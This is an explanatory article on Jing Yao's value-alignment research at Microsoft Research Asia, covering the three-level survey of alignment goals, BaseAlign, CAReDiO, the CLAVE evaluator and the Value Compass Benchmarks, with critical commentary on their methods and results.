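# Jing Yao of Microsoft Research Asia on value alignment and superalignment

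## Jing Yao's career and the question of what to align models to

Jing Yao is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research Asia who works on value alignment, which means making AI systems follow human values as well as people's instructions. Since 2023 she and her colleagues, chiefly Xiaoyuan Yi and Xing Xie, have studied which values a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) should follow, how to train a model towards them and how to check the result. Every developer has to choose what to train a model towards, but the choice often goes unexamined. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), research in the field "rarely makes an effort to define values". *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper by other researchers on steering models towards chosen values, cites four of the group's publications, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists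 in its references a survey, co-authored by Yao, on aligning systems more capable than people.

### From personalized search to value alignment

According to her Microsoft Research profile page, Jing Yao earned a bachelor's degree in 2019 and a master's in 2022, both in computer science from Renmin University of China, and joined Microsoft Research Asia in July 2022. Several researchers share her name, but her papers can be identified by their co-authors, who are Zhicheng Dou and Ji-Rong Wen on the early ones and Yi and Xie on the later ones.

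Yao's early papers concern personalized search, where the engine ranks results for one particular user. *Employing Personal Word Embeddings for Personalized Search* (Yao, Dou and Wen, 2020) gives each user a separate numerical representation of each word, learned mainly from that user's own data, because a word like "Apple" means different things to different people. *RLPer* (Yao, Dou and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by rewarding good outcomes, to treat search as a sequence of exchanges with the user instead of learning one fixed ranking strategy from old records. *USER* (Yao, Dou and colleagues, 2021) combines search and recommendation in a single model that draws on both kinds of behaviour. All of this work takes a user's past behaviour as the target, but Yao and colleagues argue in much of the later work on alignment that behaviour is an incomplete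 target.

Microsoft's publication page for Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, lists the search papers and the alignment papers together. Dou, still at Renmin, also co-wrote Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), *Value Compass Benchmarks*. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, lists eleven papers from 2025 and 2026 on its author page *Jing Yao*, and Yi and Xie co-wrote all of them.

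### The Value Compass project

Most of this work belongs to Value Compass, a project that Yi leads, according to Yi's page *Value Compass*. In *My Research Reflections 2025 Aligning AI with Human Values*, a team member recalls that the project started in mid-2023 and that the team had little earlier work on measuring a model's values to draw on, apart from questionnaires designed for people.

Microsoft lists three research questions on the project's page. The first is what values AI has and how they influence its behaviour. The second is what values AI should adopt, which the team treats partly as an empirical question of which values best reduce harm and satisfy users. The third is how to align AI with human values that differ between cultures and change over time. The methods come from the social sciences as well as computer science, and include the training methods Value FULCRA and CAReDiO,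 the evaluator CLAVE and the Value Compass Benchmarks.

In 2026 the laboratory also began to collect hard cases from outside researchers through Microsoft Research's *Global AI Value Challenge*. They submitted realistic dilemmas, such as a conflict between honesty and kindness, each with a proposed answer and a justification. AI models screened the submissions, and expert reviewers received only the dilemmas that the models failed to answer correctly. This screening only makes sense if each dilemma has a correct answer, which is not easy to reconcile with the project's third question.

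The project's team describes its goal in the terms of an August 2023 survey by Yao, Yi and colleagues, *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*. In Microsoft Research's *Shaping the Future with Societal AI*, the team says it wants to move AI beyond following instructions and preferences to embracing basic human values. Instructions, preferences and basic values are the survey's three levels. Understanding the survey's argument requires knowing how developers align a model and what psychologists mean by a basic value.

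### How developers align a language model

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Pre-training supplies knowledge and fluency. It does not make the model useful to someone with a request, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the simple reason that nobody has yet trained the model to follow instructions. Developers do this afterwards, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages:

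1. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good responses.
2. The model writes several responses to the same request and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a response and returns a score.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that it produces higher-scoring ones.

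The usual mathematics of the second stage is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. People then need to judge only a sample of responses, because the reward model scores the rest, though it also carries over any bias or inconsistency in their judgement.

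Developers also have to tell the people who rank responses what to look for. The most common standard is "helpful, honest, harmless", or HHH. According to the survey, a helpful model carries out reasonable tasks, asks for information it lacks and corrects ill-informed requests. An honest model gives accurate information and does not misrepresent what it knows or can do. A harmless model avoids offensive or discriminatory language and refuses dangerous requests, even when the refusal disappoints the user. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes these as "context-less and generic values" and argues for going beyond them.

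### Two psychological theories of values

Yao and her colleagues rely most on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that motivate action and serve as standards for judging it. They apply across situations, unlike norms and attitudes about particular actions. Schwartz identifies ten values, each with its own underlying motivation, and arranges them in four groups.

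| Group | Values | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independence and readiness for change |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restriction and keeping to the past |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | One's own interests and success relative to others |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare and interests of others |

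Hedonism, the tenth value, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. The values form a circle in which openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. An action that serves one value tends to conflict with the values opposite it. According to the theory, people in all cultures recognise all ten values, but individuals rank them differently, and the ranking guides what they do when values compete.

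Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and start a business. An encouraging answer favours self-direction, and a cautious one favours security. Both answers could be helpful, honest and harmless, so HHH does not distinguish between them.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed, explains moral judgement through a small set of innate foundations. The original five are care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation.

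### Instructions as the goal

Yao and colleagues sorted the alignment research of the time by its alignment goal, meaning what developers try to align a model to. The most basic goal is for the model to complete the tasks people give it. This requires the output to be correct, but not pleasant or safe.

Developers represent this goal as a dataset of triples, each with an instruction, an input and the desired output, and fine-tune the model on them. People can ask for an unlimited variety of things, so most of the effort went into covering more kinds of requests. The Natural Instructions dataset had 61 tasks, its successor 1,616, and OPT-IML Bench 1,991. Other teams had language models rephrase existing instructions or invent new ones, or they added worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Researchers evaluate the result on material held back from training. The easiest test uses new examples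 from a familiar dataset, a harder one uses new data for a known type of task, and the hardest uses whole categories of task that were left out of training. Researchers can also use a strong model such as GPT-4 as a judge to compare the answers of two other models.

According to the paper, the definition is too narrow, because a model can follow instructions and still produce text that is terse, hard to read or toxic.

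### Preferences as the goal

At the next level, the model should also do its tasks in the way people like. These preferences are implicit. People reveal them by choosing one response over another, without writing down the principle behind the choice.

The training data can consist of demonstrations. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had human labelers write answers to about 13,000 instructions. Demonstrations are expensive, and people struggle to write good ones for some tasks, so developers often ask people to compare responses instead and train a reward model on the comparisons. Feedback from models is cheaper. One method, ALMoST, generates comparisons by assuming that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt usually gives the better response.

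Evaluation at this level combines benchmarks with human raters who compare responses. The benchmarks include TruthfulQA for truthfulness and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of roughly 100,000 prompts, for toxic language. Many studies also report the average score from a reward model, but this score is weak evidence when the reward model was trained on the same data, because a rise then shows only that the optimisation worked.

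Yao and colleagues name two faults. Models learn general patterns poorly from a limited set of judgements about particular responses. They may also behave differently on similar questions because the people who judge have biases and contradict one another.

The line between this level and the next is less clear than the survey implies. The survey classifies InstructGPT under preferences, yet a value principle guided its training data. OpenAI asked its labelers to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) recounts, and then collapsed their feedback into a single reward signal.

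### Values as the goal

Yao and colleagues define human values as a comprehensive measure of what is good and bad and what ought to be done, from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. A model aligned at this level would use value principles to guide its own behaviour. Yao and colleagues found three families of principles in use. The most widespread is HHH (helpful, honest and harmless). The second is social norms, which researchers often write as "rules of thumb", short statements about whether an action is acceptable in a given situation. The third is basic value theories such as Schwartz's, which few AI researchers had used by 2023.

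The survey's most useful distinction is between aligning models to desirable behaviours and aligning them to intrinsic values. In the first approach, which is more common, people pick the more helpful or less harmful response and the model learns from their choices. The principles behind those choices shape the data, but the model is never given them. The second approach states the principles explicitly. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own harmful responses, and the revisions become training data. Sparrow, a dialogue system from DeepMind, used a reward model that scores responses against explicit rules. Even Constitutional AI does not fully meet the survey's standard, because the final model learns from demonstrations produced using the principles and not directly from the principles.

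Tests for this level took several forms in 2023. Safety benchmarks test how a model responds to risky requests, and social norm benchmarks test its moral judgement of everyday situations. Researchers also gave models questionnaires designed for people, including the World Values Survey, and one such study found that model opinions leaned towards those of the United States, Europe and South America. Yao and colleagues noted that nobody had yet established whether these questionnaires are usable on language models.

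They also criticized the principles. A rule of thumb covers one type of situation, and no collection of rules can cover every situation. HHH is broad enough for most cases but has no settled order of priority when its parts conflict. A small number of researchers wrote many of the detailed rules without much outside discussion. Bingbing Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) later turned these criticisms into metrics, scoring sets of principles on whether they cover diverse scenarios, give clear guidance and avoid contradicting one another. They reported better alignment from a hierarchical set from which the system retrieves the principles that fit each scenario.

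### The case for intrinsic values

In a summary of *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Yao (2023) argued that feedback on specific behaviours can align most of a model's surface behaviour, but that the result is weak in comprehensiveness, generalization and stability. In Yao's view, because a few principles underlie the uncountable behaviours a model might produce, aligning it to those principles offers "a promising opportunity" to handle cases that the training data never covered.

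Four lines of research follow from this in Yao's summary:

- **A value system.** It should be scientific, cover all situations, hold up in extreme cases and have practical evidence behind it. Yao considers Schwartz's theory and Moral Foundations Theory promising because social scientists have already tested them.
- **A better way to represent the goal in training.** The signal should generalize to unfamiliar cases, stay consistent in dilemmas where a small difference in priorities changes the right action, and be open to inspection.
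- **Automatic evaluation at several levels of difficulty.** The full survey spells these out, from understanding a value, through judging a situation correctly, to acting on the value in a dilemma.
- **Algorithms that teach principles directly.** They should also adapt, since values differ between populations and change.

The argument is plausible, but in 2023 it was still a hypothesis. The survey contains no experiment comparing a model trained on basic values with one trained on preferences, and its authors acknowledged that nobody had investigated how Schwartz's values relate to the risks of large models. They also said both theories describe people and might need adapting for AI.

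The survey's definition of values concerns what ought to be done, while Schwartz's theory describes what motivates people and includes power among its ten motivations. The survey does not resolve this difference. Schwartz's theory provides terms for describing a model's priorities, but no way to determine which priorities are right. It also provides no single human ranking to copy, since Schwartz holds that people rank the values differently. Researchers still have to choose what to align models to, though the theory makes that choice easier to state and measure.

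The "evolution" of alignment goals in the survey is not strictly chronological. Its references date work on ethical norms to 2020 and HHH to 2021, before InstructGPT and several of the large instruction datasets.

Most later surveys did not keep the three-level division, although Yi still opened with it in *Value Compass Leaderboard*, a talk on the group's evaluation platform. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed over 400 papers using six goals from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, which add intentions, desires and interests to the original three. It also chose values as the main goal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) instead classifies research by what a model should do with human disagreement and by whose preferences define success.

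## Training a model towards chosen values or a culture

The 2023 survey argued for basic values but included no experiment. In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024) labelled about 20,000 model responses by which of Schwartz's ten values each supports or opposes, and used the labels to train a model towards a chosen set of values. A later method, CAReDiO, trains models towards the culture of a particular country.

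### The case against lists of risks

Developers often turned "helpful, honest, harmless" into a list of known risks, such as hate speech, privacy violations and financial crime. Yao and colleagues argue that such lists lack clarity, adaptability and transparency. They are unclear about what people want because they cover a limited number of situations and their items can conflict. They adapt poorly because they reflect the problems noticed so far, from the standpoint of a particular culture. They offer little transparency because the label "unsafe" doesn't show which values a response violates.

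Their alternative is the value vector, a list of ten numbers, one for each of Schwartz's values. A response gets +1 for a value it supports, −1 for one it opposes and 0 for one it does not involve. The same format can represent the priorities of a person or a country, with fractions for intermediate weights.

To support the argument, they plotted 500 labelled responses. Safe responses mostly supported security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and unsafe ones mostly opposed them. Particular risks were also associated with particular values, for example illegal activity with security, and bias and toxicity with universalism.

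There is less evidence that the vectors can anticipate new risks. It comes from one kind of case, workplace manipulation, which existing benchmarks did not list. In the example, a user agrees to work through the weekend because the boss asked, and the model calls this commendable and offers efficiency tips. The response supports the value of achievement and opposes self-direction and security. The vector describes this problem well, but a person had to think of the case first.

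### How the dataset was built

Most of the questions came from two existing collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, about 8,000 from one and 1,700 from the other. These prompts rarely involve hedonism or stimulation, so the team had GPT-4 write 6,000 more. One of these asks whether a person should work long hours and earn more or accept less pay for more leisure. Several models, including Alpaca-7B, LLaMA2-7B, GPT-4 and Gemini, generated the responses.

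The labels are based on 58 concrete items that spell out Schwartz's ten values, such as "have privacy" or "be honest". GPT-4 labelled each response five times, with a different prompt each time. In one, GPT-4 had to identify all the relevant items at once. In another, the items were split into two groups, and in a third, GPT-4 went through them one by one. The other two prompts included an instruction to act as an expert in Schwartz's theory and listed the items in a different order. The prompts used 54 of the 58 items, leaving out those without a clear link to a single value.

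The team converted the item labels into ten-number vectors and took a majority vote. They then measured how far the five vectors v₁ to v₅ departed from the winning vector v:

θ = (1/5) × Σⱼ sum(|v − vⱼ|)

A change from 0 to +1 counts as one step, and a change from −1 to +1 counts as two. If θ exceeded 0.8, meaning more than four steps across all fifty labels, three annotators with at least a master's degree in psychology or a related field corrected the result.

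In a check of 200 responses, the annotators unanimously accepted more than 85% of GPT-4's labels where θ was below 0.8, and 75% where it was higher, but they could already see the labels, which makes agreement easier. The five votes also come from five prompts to GPT-4, which can average out the effects of wording but not a bias that GPT-4 brings to all of them. This is a concern because *VALUEFLOW* reports that when several models rated how strongly a text expressed a value, their ratings flipped between support and opposition at a rate of 48%, and ranking texts against one another reduced the rate only to 29%.

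### BaseAlign and its reward

Yao and colleagues then trained a value evaluator, a small language model that predicts the vector of a new response. For each of the ten values, it takes the value's definition, the question and the response, and returns a score between −1 and +1. Its accuracy was 87.0% overall, but only 77.5% on security and 71.1% on benevolence, two of the values that matter most for safety. Values such as tradition (98.1%), which answers to harmful questions probably seldom involve, raised the average.

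The alignment method, BaseAlign, uses this evaluator in place of the usual reward model. Developers choose a target vector E, and each response earns

R = −dist(value vector of the response, E).

The closer a response is to the target, the higher its reward. The team measured closeness by Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. Training then proceeds as in RLHF.

For the main experiment, they set the target to +1 on five values and 0 on the other five. The dataset's example question is "How much do hitmen cost?" One response warns that hiring a hitman is illegal and offers help to someone in danger, while the other quotes prices from $200 to $2,500.

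| Value | Target | Refusal | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Conformity | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Benevolence | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Universalism | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | −2 | −4 |

The refusal scores highest, as it should. But counting mismatches treats opposing a value and ignoring it as the same error. A response that touched no value would score −5, below the price list, which earns a point for competently doing what the user asked. Adding up the size of each gap would rank them more sensibly, with the refusal at −2, the response that touched no value at −5 and the price list at −6.

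The target is also the same for every question. This is reasonable for prompts about crime, where a good answer nearly always supports security, but less so for a request to fix a spreadsheet.

### How well BaseAlign worked

The team trained Alpaca-7B on 15,328 harmful prompts and compared BaseAlign with ordinary RLHF. Both reward models learned from the same responses, but the labels for the RLHF one showed only which response in each pair was less harmful. BaseAlign produced the more harmless model and lost less helpfulness, according to automatic scores, GPT-4 and human judges. It roughly matched RLHF with a reward model trained on five times as much preference data. In one example, a self-described insurance scammer asked for ideas. The original model suggested tripping over a loose brick, while the trained one refused and warned that staging a scam is illegal.

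This is good evidence that value vectors can work as a training signal. The claim that the method needs less data depends on how the data is counted, because a vector of ten labels carries much more information than a single preference and takes more work to produce. GPT-4 was also both the main source of the labels and one of the judges. Each result comes from a single training run.

The team then tried five other targets, two focused on a single value each and three representing countries. For the countries, they used the European Social Survey, which asks people how much they resemble the people in short descriptions. They averaged each country's answers and rescaled them to between −1 and +1. A lower distance from the target is better.

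| Target | Before training | After BaseAlign | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.001 | 0.512 | 49% |
| Benevolence | 0.832 | 0.794 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 3.298 | 2.243 | 32% |
| France | 3.384 | 2.519 | 26% |
| Netherlands | 3.169 | 2.408 | 24% |

All five distances fell, but the evaluator that measured them also supplied the reward, so a model that had learned to exploit the evaluator's mistakes would show the same improvement. The result for benevolence is especially hard to interpret because the change is tiny and the evaluator is least accurate on that value.

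The country results are a weak test of cultural adaptability. All three countries are in Western Europe, and their averages all rank benevolence first, universalism second and power last, so a model could move closer to all three by learning that common pattern. The best evidence that the models learned something more specific is that they kept a difference between the French average, which ranks security above self-direction, and the Dutch average, which ranks them the other way round. A stronger test would also have measured the French model against the Dutch target.

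The distance measure is also unclear. The authors name only Hamming distance, which counts mismatches. But the labels are −1, 0 or +1, and none of these can equal a target such as 0.4362, the British value for security, so a plain count would give every labelled response the maximum distance of ten. The reported distances must come from some graded measure instead.

### CAReDiO and the choice of cultural examples

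*CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) drops the value vector and instead fine-tunes the model on questions with culturally typical answers. Because the model sees only examples, this is a step back from intrinsic values to desirable behaviours, in the 2023 survey's terms. But it allows much richer content. For example, filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents, is central to the Chinese data and has no entry of its own among Schwartz's ten values.

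They study which examples teach a model a culture most efficiently. A good example should be representative, meaning that members of the culture widely share the view, and distinctive, meaning that other cultures would answer differently. An example can have one quality without the other. In earlier datasets, gender equality is an important topic but is shared across cultures, while Chinese tea culture is distinctive but reveals little about core values.

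To score representativeness, a language model plays a group of raters from the culture. For each rater, the score of an answer y to a question x is

log p(culture | x, y) − log p(culture | x),

or how much the answer strengthens the rater's belief that it comes from the culture in question. If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, for instance, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The method averages the scores over all the raters. In practice the correspondence is looser, since the scoring prompt printed in the paper asks the role-player to rate cultural points from 1 to 5.

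To measure distinctiveness, the language model answers the same question several times, each time in the role of a member of a different culture. Software then compares the candidate answer with all of these answers and estimates the probability that it does not come from another culture. The overall score combines the two measures with a bonus for differing from examples already in the set.

CAReDiO improves its examples in a loop:

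1. The language model writes questions on topics such as family obligations, work and religion.
2. Playing various members of the culture, it writes several answers to each question. It also sees answers from other cultures, so that it can avoid repeating them.
3. The method scores the answers and keeps the best one.
4. The language model rewrites the question to draw out more of what scored well, and the loop returns to step 2.

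Nothing is trained until the loop ends. The team then removes near-duplicates and fine-tunes a model on the highest-scoring examples.

### Results on 15 cultures

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 15 countries, including the United States, China, Poland and Nigeria. The benchmarks cover cultural knowledge, opinion surveys and open-ended conversation. The table gives average scores, and higher is better. "Role-play" means just telling the model to answer as a chatbot that knows the country's culture well.

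| Model | Unchanged | Role-play | Best earlier dataset tested | CAReDiO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.45 | 59.39 | 59.05 | 63.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.18 | 59.44 | 60.43 | 62.51 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.76 | 68.62 | 68.67 | 70.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.10 | 72.35 | 72.04 | 73.37 |

CAReDiO has the highest score in every row. Its lead over role-play, which requires one sentence in a prompt, is more than three points for the two small models but only about one point for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 with role-play and no extra training scored 74.09, higher than any score in the table. The method therefore looks most useful for small models that an organisation wants to run itself.

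The method also needs little data. The main comparisons use 1,000 examples per culture, but the paper reports effective alignment with as few as 200, and the earliest examples contribute most. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone. In a separate test on Qwen, the average was 61.83 with both, 59.43 with representativeness alone and 58.50 with distinctiveness alone.

About three-quarters of Qwen's gain over the unchanged model comes from one benchmark, Prism, in which a judge rates open-ended answers from 1 to 5. Under the team's rubric, human raters give a culturally neutral answer a 2 and reserve higher marks for answers with visible cultural content. This favours models that display their culture, whether or not the user wants it. When a user asked how to get on better with a boss, the model trained for South Korea mentioned *jeong*, a Korean idea of emotional attachment,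 and recommended "ddeokbokki nights", named after a rice-cake dish. Some Koreans might find that apt, while others might find it a caricature. Native annotators from four countries did prefer CAReDiO's answers to the alternatives, though there were only three annotators per country.

On multiple-choice questions testing factual knowledge about culture, Qwen got worse for five of the 15 countries, with scores falling most for China (9.7%) and Singapore (8.3%). The benchmark has only about 27 questions per region, so some of these changes may be noise.

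### Can a model stand in for a culture's members?

A language model plays all the raters in CAReDiO's loop: 15 ordinary people with demographic profiles taken from the World Values Survey, plus several cultural experts and cross-cultural researchers. No real member of a culture takes part, although the theory behind the method, Cultural Consensus Theory, concerns what culturally competent people agree on.

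Yao and colleagues checked this substitution by having GPT-5 play seven roles for each country and predict the most common answer to survey questions. A single role was right 58.63% of the time on average, and the consensus of the seven was right 59.92% of the time. The gain from consensus was larger for Poland (2.92 points) and Russia (2.56) than for the United States (0.67). Role-play helped far more than consensus did, since GPT-5 was right only 46.27% of the time without it. Yao and colleagues conclude that the method needs raters with enough cultural knowledge to recognise shared views, rather than faithful simulations of individuals.

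That is a fair reply, but the consensus still missed the most common human answer about 40% of the time. One model plays all seven roles, so they will tend to agree on whatever it has wrong. The authors accept that the method inherits gaps in the model's knowledge and may struggle with cultures that appear little in its training data, and they suggest adding human annotation for those cultures. They also worked only in English. Native speakers could replace some of the simulated raters.

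### Which kind of pluralism

*Value FULCRA* and *CAReDiO*, both with Yao as first author, argue that a model should be adjustable to different people and cultures because their priorities differ. *CAReDiO* calls alignment with diverse cultural values "both an ethical and practical necessity". In *Value FULCRA*, the target values can come from a panel of experts, a national survey or a questionnaire that an individual user fills in.

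This is one of three kinds of pluralism that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes. Suppose again that someone asks whether to leave a steady job and start a business. Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out all the reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from one specified perspective, such as that of a user who puts security first. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a given population would, so if 70% of them would advise caution, the model advises caution 70% of the time.

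Yao's work belongs to the steerable category. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places both cultural alignment and personalization there, and Guo, Yao and colleagues use the term in the title of their 2025 paper on counterfactual reasoning. The approach suits a user who wants advice that fits their own priorities. It works less well for a whole country, because one vector or one typical answer hides disagreement among its people, a weakness that Wu and Bodhwani identify in cultural alignment generally. When asked about the death penalty, CAReDiO's Chinese model described it as a tool for restoring social balance and cited Confucian values. An Overton answer would also have included Chinese arguments against the death penalty.

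The alternatives also have drawbacks. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to reproduce the spread of answers in American opinion polls. The model came closer to that spread on questions it had not seen, but the same base model lost its creative ability when trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

Steering a model towards particular values can also make it less safe. Yao co-authored *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025), which Microsoft lists among the Value Compass project's representative publications. The *Value FULCRA* results suggest how such harm could arise. Unsafe responses tended to oppose security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, so a model aligned to a user whose questionnaire gives these values little weight might be more likely to produce such responses.

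Yao and colleagues warn that someone could use BaseAlign to align a model with unethical or malicious values. Nothing in the method prevents this, and changing the target does not require a new reward model. With a target of +1 on achievement, −1 on security and conformity, and 0 elsewhere, the hitman price list would get a perfect score of 0 and the refusal would get −4.

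## Measuring the values in a model's answers

BaseAlign depends on a second model that scores the values in each response, and any claim about which values a model holds needs a similar measurement. For such measurements, Yao and colleagues have built CLAVE, which evaluates the values in responses, and the Value Compass Benchmarks, a public platform that uses CLAVE to compare models.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

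The simplest way to learn a model's values is to ask about them. In discriminative evaluation, researchers give the model a questionnaire or a multiple-choice question and record its answers. In generative evaluation, they describe a realistic situation, let the model write freely and infer its values from the text.

Yao and colleagues prefer generative evaluation because discriminative tests mostly show what a model knows about values. A model trained on a lot of writing about ethics can pick the approved option and still give harmful help when a user asks for it. When Yao's team tested Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo against Moral Foundations Theory, both models scored very high on moral judgements and questionnaires, but much lower when they had to write their own responses.

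So a good questionnaire score does not guarantee good behaviour. But some of the drop may come from harder questions rather than the change of format, because generative tests of this kind use provocative scenarios.

Free text also has no answer key, which makes generative evaluation only as good as the evaluator that reads it.

### How CLAVE reads a response

*CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) combines two kinds of evaluator with opposite weaknesses. A large commercial model such as GPT-4 handles unfamiliar wording well but is hard to steer away from its built-in understanding of a value. A small model fine-tuned on human labels learns the annotators' understanding but is less reliable on new phrasing. CLAVE connects the two through "value concepts", short, general descriptions of behaviour.

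Suppose a user announces a plan to "go out with a bang" by killing a lot of people, and a chatbot replies that it cannot support violence. CLAVE has to classify the reply as supporting the value of security, opposing it or unrelated to it.

1. Before it meets this reply, GPT-4 reads labelled examples for security, four similar ones at a time, and writes down general features that explain the labels. One such concept is "Advising against actions that intentionally harm others". Software then groups concepts that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group.
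2. GPT-4 reads the new reply and describes what in it bears on security, such as the refusal to encourage violence. Software looks for the closest stored concept, which here would be the one about advising against harm. If no stored concept is similar enough, CLAVE uses GPT-4's new description instead.
3. A small model, fine-tuned on the labelled examples and their concepts, takes the reply, the definition of security and the matched concept, and returns the most probable label. The right one here is "adhere to".

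On its own, GPT-4 misjudged this reply on security but judged it correctly when asked about the risk of violence.

The concepts help because very different texts can share the same concept. In another of the paper's examples, a fine-tuned Llama model correctly judged a reply that discouraged burning down a house for the insurance money, but misjudged a refusal to explain how to join a terrorist organisation. CLAVE reduced both to "discouraging illegal activities and advising lawful actions" and judged both correctly. But it was clearly less accurate when it had to fall back on a new description in step 2, which is a weakness because the tool is meant to catch risks that nobody has listed yet.

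### How accurate CLAVE is

Yao and colleagues assembled ValEval, a benchmark of more than 13,000 labelled examples, to test evaluators. It covers 14 categories of social risk, Schwartz's ten values and the five moral foundations. Three annotators with training in psychology or a related field labelled each example, and a majority vote determined the final label.

Each value system has three test sets. The original set resembles the training data. The perturbed set contains altered versions of the original examples, some reworded without changing the correct label and some changed just enough to flip it. The generalized set comes from a different dataset. The table shows percentage accuracy on Schwartz's values. The paper's results do not specify which model received the plain prompt, but its text implies GPT-4.

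| Evaluator | Original | Perturbed | Generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 53.79 | 68.13 | 71.62 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 76.29 | 70.89 | 76.19 |
| CLAVE with Mistral-7B | 75.26 | 75.05 | 82.45 |
| Crowd workers | 60.21 | 68.65 | 88.91 |

CLAVE scores about one point below the fine-tuned model on familiar material and four to six points above it elsewhere, as its design should allow. Its score on the generalized set may overstate its ability, though. Three other prompting methods all scored exactly 82.35% on that set, and one of them scored only 16.46% on the original. The most likely explanation is that most of the set's examples share one label and these methods gave it almost every time. If so, CLAVE did barely better than a method that always gives the same answer.

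CLAVE with Mistral-7B scored 35.25% on the generalized set for moral foundations, close to random guessing among three labels. Crowd workers scored 49.25%. Kaleido, an older evaluator built for human values, scored 64.75%, though it did poorly on most of the other sets.

According to its abstract, CLAVE can adapt to any value system with fewer than 100 labelled samples per value. The main training set has up to 100 for each label, which comes to about 246 per value for Schwartz's theory. In experiments with less training data, CLAVE's lead over a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B was widest with only 10 or 20 samples. This partly supports the claim, but the accuracies in the table came from training on more data than the abstract suggests. The results and the models tested also date from 2024, so it is unclear whether a current frontier model would still need the help of a small one.

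### The Value Compass Benchmarks

The platform, which Yi has also presented as the Value Compass Leaderboard, scores 33 models on 27 dimensions. Ten are Schwartz's values, five are the moral foundations, six are categories of harm from an existing safety benchmark, and six belong to a value system that researchers derived from language models.

A questionnaire score is the average probability that the model picks the preferred answer. Yao and colleagues replace it with

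s(v) = average of P(v | x, y) over test items x and the model's responses y,

where P(v | x, y) is the evaluator's estimate that response y to item x expresses value v. If a model wrote three responses and CLAVE put the probability of benevolence at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its benevolence score would be 0.6.

The result depends heavily on the test items. Asked whether the government should invest in better firefighting equipment, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-Turbo both agree and give much the same reasons, so the question reveals nothing about how they differ. The platform uses another language model to write better items, and trains or prompts it to maximise

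(1 − α) × D + α × I.

D measures how far the models' value profiles diverge on an item, and is zero when they all express the same values. I measures how strongly the responses reveal any values, which rules out items such as chemistry questions. The setting α balances the two. In the paper's example, the generator turns a bland question about whether to present a project at work into one from an introverted, anxious user whose manager wants the presentation. The team can run the generator again when a new model comes out, and plans to publish all the items except the newest round so that developers cannot train on the current test.

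In a comparison of four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a static benchmark gave nearly identical scores, while the generated items separated the models clearly. These differences help in choosing between models, but they are weak evidence of accuracy because the generator's purpose is to find items that separate models. Two models with very different scores on these items may still give similar answers to most everyday questions.

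Users can combine the scores by choosing the dimensions they care about, giving each a weight and selecting a formula from welfare economics. The formula can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 90 on security and 30 on self-direction, while model B scores 55 on both. A has the higher average (60 against 55), but B ranks higher under a Rawlsian formula, which uses only the lowest score, and under a Bernoulli–Nash formula, which multiplies the scores.

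The platform also correlates each model's profile on Schwartz's values with national profiles from the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The national profiles come from questionnaires in which people describe themselves, a method the team distrusts for models, so the model and national profiles measure somewhat different things.

### What the scores reveal

According to a findings report on the Value Compass Benchmarks site, models broadly share the same order of priorities. They score highest on universalism, benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on stimulation, hedonism and power, much as people do in surveys across cultures. Most models' value profiles are closest to those of France, the United Kingdom and the United States. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, both developed in China, are not markedly closer to the Chinese profile than other models.

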